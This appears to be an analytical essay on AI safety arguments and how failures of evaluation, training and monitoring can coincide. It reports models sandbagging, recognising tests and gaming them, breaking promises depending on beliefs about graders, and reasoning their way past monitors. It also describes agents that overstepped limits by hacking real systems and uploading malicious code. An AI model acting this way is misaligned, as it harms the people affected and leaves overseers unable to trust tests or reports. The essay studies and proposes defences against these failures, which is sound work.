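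Another remedy is to test the auditors with deliberately flawed models. One team trains some models to underperform on purpose, or sandbag, and another team tries to tell them apart from normal ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an auditing game like this in 2025 to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. If auditors miss the planted models, a clean result from them on other models means little. Catching the planted models is reassuring only to the extent that a model trained to underperform resembles one that underperforms to protect its own goals.

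### Evaluation awareness

Good behaviour in a test supports the propensity leg only if the model would behave the same way elsewhere. A model that recognises the test may be behaving well because it is being tested, just as a clean test record may be due to a broken oracle. Recognition can also lower or raise capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web research test and decrypted the test's answers.

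AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, the highest rate measured so far (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

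The 96% is the share of tests in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, which it could do without concluding that it was or changing its behaviour. The figure also has to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model raises the possibility in 96% of tests, and behaves well whenever it suspects a test but badly otherwise. If it also raises the possibility in 90% of real tasks, it will behave well in at least 90% of them. If it does so in only 5% of real tasks, it could behave badly in up to 95% of them despite good test results.

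An assessor can assume the worst and ignore every run in which the model suspected a test. By the testing formula, 1,000 clean runs give 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such situations. If the model suspected a test in 96% of those runs, only 40 count, and the limit rises to about 7%. Even those 40 may be misleading, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. For one audit, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention an evaluation, and conceded that this was far from enough.

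Anthropic has its own measure for Mythos 5.2, which uses the model's internal activity and is meant to detect when awareness of the test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored high on this measure, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Because it concerns the model's choices, the 43% figure is closer to what an assessor needs than the 96%. But cheema complains that Anthropic does not say whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

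### Which way awareness pushes the results

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the decisions of six models in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved less safely in the tests than in real use, so the tests understated their safety.

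Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved them substantially in the other. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. The results may therefore depend more on what a model thinks a test is for than on whether it notices the test.

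An informal experiment found an effect in the opposite direction that still fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured. peralice tested only one added line in one environment, over a couple of days, and calls the result very tentative.

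Apollo Research and OpenAI measured the effect of such beliefs more carefully in a study that 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026) summarises. They trained two copies of a late training version of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. The first copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task. The second learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise its supervisor not to edit a file that it needed to edit to complete its task. The first copy broke the promise 87% of the time, and the second 9%. A developer who saw only the second copy's results might take them as evidence of honesty, although they mostly reflected what the model believed about the grader.

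Bad behaviour is still informative when a model believes it is being tested. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It often reasoned that the people it targeted were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise and found the model's justifications invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

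An improvement is harder to interpret. When Anthropic recreated its own earlier incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise the evaluation. The improvement supports the propensity leg much more if it comes from training.

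### Realistic tests and internal readings

One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary work. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* describes a test setup that imitates the programming tool Claude Code so closely that models could hardly tell its records from those of real use. Any remaining awareness of being tested came from the task itself. This cue is difficult to remove because a test of sabotage has to offer a chance to commit sabotage, and such chances may be rare in normal work.

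AISI gave models records of work that already contained sabotage and let them continue the work. It found that Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, but named evaluation awareness and the limited number of scenarios as weaknesses of the test.

Interpretability offers evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes research suggesting that a model has a small working memory, whose contents it can report, and that evaluation awareness and hidden goals appear there before they reach the output. An auditor who could read this memory could use it to check the model's account of itself. However, other processing happens outside this memory, so a model could still have hidden goals or be aware of an evaluation even if neither appears there.

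Tools for detecting evaluation awareness can also be wrong. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that probes, which look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity, may respond to the format of a prompt instead. It recommends combining several measurements. It also cites an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity and made it behave more as it would in use. This weakens the assumption that awareness does not matter, but an assessor who relies on tests of the altered model has to assume that the alteration changed nothing else important.

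### Monitoring that relies on inability

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. If a monitor depends on the model being too weak to deceive it, the monitoring leg relies on the inability leg. Both legs can then weaken together as models improve, even if nobody changes the monitor.

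Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one measurement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing anything down that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as 凤凰网科技 reports. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. The more a model can work out without writing, the less a monitor can learn from its written reasoning. AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

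In a description of Astra quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI calls the model's underlying alignment "the main lever" for avoiding harm from misalignment in large-scale outside use, with monitoring as an additional layer. This means the safeguard leg cannot make up for much if the propensity leg turns out to be wrong.

A model's written reasoning also serves several purposes. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, distinguishes auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. People may read the model's reasoning for all three, so one misleading explanation can affect the propensity leg, the safeguard leg and the record of past incidents.

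This happened in part when Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. In July, Anthropic described this and two similar incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the real internet a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event, they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too relied on what the model wrote and wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated.

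Other safeguards did better. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the filters used on publicly released models would have stopped the three main incidents, but neither safeguard was running at the time. Anthropic also believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the test computers had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Isolation of this kind removes the shared assumption more completely than a better monitor does, because it can work whether or not the model is honest. It instead assumes that people have configured the system correctly, which they had not done in these incidents. This still improves the overall argument, because a configuration mistake and a hidden goal have different causes, and an engineer can check the configuration without asking the model. The drawback is that many useful agents need access to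 the internet or to company systems.

### Models that judge related models

A monitor or grader can also make the same errors as the model it checks, without being deceived. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to monitor Opus 4.6, and its August 2026 risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. If related models have learned the same mistaken idea of what counts as harmless, the grader will approve behaviour it should flag. The inability leg has the same problem if an AI grader wrongly marks a dangerous answer as useless.

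Adding another grader helps only if it misses different bad actions from the first. Two graders that each miss 20% of bad actions would together miss 4% if their errors were independent. If the second missed half of the bad actions that the first missed, they would together miss 10%.

Using a grader from another company is sensible, and METR recommended using several different models for important reviews. But companies may train their models on similar material with similar methods. Järviniemi and colleagues found results similar to those for Mythos 5 in models from other providers. Human reviewers are less likely to share a model's errors, but they can read only a small part of what it does, and the same explanation may mislead them, as it did Anthropic's staff at first.

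Developers can measure some of this dependence by giving both graders the same known bad actions and counting how many both miss. As in the experiment with faults planted in railway signalling programs, the result applies only to the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

### A clean record that depends on detection

A clean record in use seems to support all three legs, so harm that nobody notices makes every one of them look better.

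Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups Claude's unintended actions into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data, and getting around the limits of one of its tools. Some of the cases involved websites run by government agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal, but that judgement could not account for cases nobody had found.

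A more serious incident, in January, went unnoticed for more than six months. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts in July, Anthropic reported three other cases in which models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident, and Anthropic identified that set only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents, but no others as severe.

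Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on the method, much like testing an oracle on known failures. It shows that the search can find the kinds of incidents people had already recognised. It provides less evidence about harm that Claude, as the reviewer, would not recognise.

In the earlier example, three clean weeks at a million uses a day gave a limit of about one serious incident in 7 million uses. If people notice only one such incident in ten, the limit becomes about one in 700,000, or ten incidents a week. An assessor therefore needs an estimate of the detection rate to convert a clean record into a limit on harm. Waiting longer does not remove the uncertainty about that rate, because it applies to every week of the record. Better logging, searches for known incidents and an easy way for outsiders to report problems can raise the rate.

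### Failure modes shared by alignment techniques

The propensity leg may depend on several training techniques, which can also share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) took seven techniques and seven general conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged from the literature which conditions would threaten each technique.

Three of the techniques are close to current practice: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. The others are debate between AI systems; representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity; iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems; and Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act. Their table gives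 these totals:

| Condition | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | 4 | 0 |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | 4 | 0 |
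| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| Developers will not or cannot bear the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

Training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, and training on human ratings has five of them. Using all three therefore gives much less protection than three independent methods would. Debate and representation engineering share only the first weakness in the table, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, although nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

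Dung and Mai call their work an "exploratory theoretical analysis", and it contains no experiments. Some of their judgements are debatable. For example, their table marks iterated amplification as unaffected by early deception and collusion, but their text names both as possible problems for it. They also give no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether a weakness shared by two techniques is very unlikely to matter or almost certain to.

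The table omits monitoring and safety tests by design, so it gives little evidence about whether the safeguard leg would fail at the same time. Training techniques are also closer to barriers than to legs, since they are meant to make the model safer. They matter to the argument when a developer counts them as separate reasons to believe the model has no dangerous goals.

### What one shared failure does to three legs

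Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. Most real arguments lie between these extremes, and even a small chance of a shared failure can account for most of the chance that every technique fails at once.

Take an inability, a propensity and a safeguard leg, each with 20% doubt. If they are independent, the total doubt is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now suppose that a 5% chance of one shared failure lies within each 20%. The shared failure might be a model with hidden goals that recognises tests and misleads its monitors. Without it, each leg still fails for its own reasons with probability 0.15 / 0.95, or about 15.8%. The total doubt is then

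0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054.

This is about 5.4%, nearly seven times as much as before, although no single leg has become weaker. The shared failure accounts for 5 of the 5.4 points. An assessor who wants to reduce the total has several options:

| Change to the argument | Total doubt |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4% |
| Halve the doubt about every leg to 10%, but leave the shared 5% | 5.0% |
| Add a fourth leg with 20% doubt that has the same shared failure | 5.1% |
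| Halve the chance of the shared failure to 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Make one of the three legs immune to it, still with 20% doubt | 1.5% |
| Add a fourth leg with 20% doubt that is immune to it | 1.1% |

More alignment tests of a kind that the model recognises add evidence under the same assumption and achieve very little, as in the second row. Realistic tests and interpretability are closer to the fourth row, since they can make a hidden goal less likely to escape notice, but neither rules that out.

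Training a model to perform fully on capability tests could make the inability leg immune to the shared doubt for tasks with checkable answers, and isolation could do the same for a safeguard. Deliberately flawed test models help an assessor estimate how large the shared 5% doubt is, and the estimate may go up, but they do not change the doubt by themselves.

### How far outside evaluators help

Outside evaluators have different staff and less to gain from a model's release, so they can remove links between legs that come from sharing one company's people and incentives. Their independence does not remove evaluation awareness, because the model may recognise their tests as easily as the developer's. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model referred to being tested so often that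 the results were unreliable.

How much an outside review adds depends on what the reviewers can access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of the August report for METR. They call their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Such a review can find bad reasoning, but it adds no evidence about the model, and any false observation in the report will also mislead the reviewers. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

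METR's investigation of the four hacking incidents has much broader terms. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. The arrangement proved useful before the investigation was complete. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its first scan had missed. Until then, everyone who relied on that scan had assumed it was complete.

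*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends a repeated audit across developers, with deeper access than public disclosures provide, because what companies publish about monitoring rests largely on their own evaluations. The auditors could be embedded in the companies or work for an independent verification body. If they gave the same cases to every company's monitors, they could also measure how often the monitors miss the same ones, which no developer can learn by testing only its own monitors.
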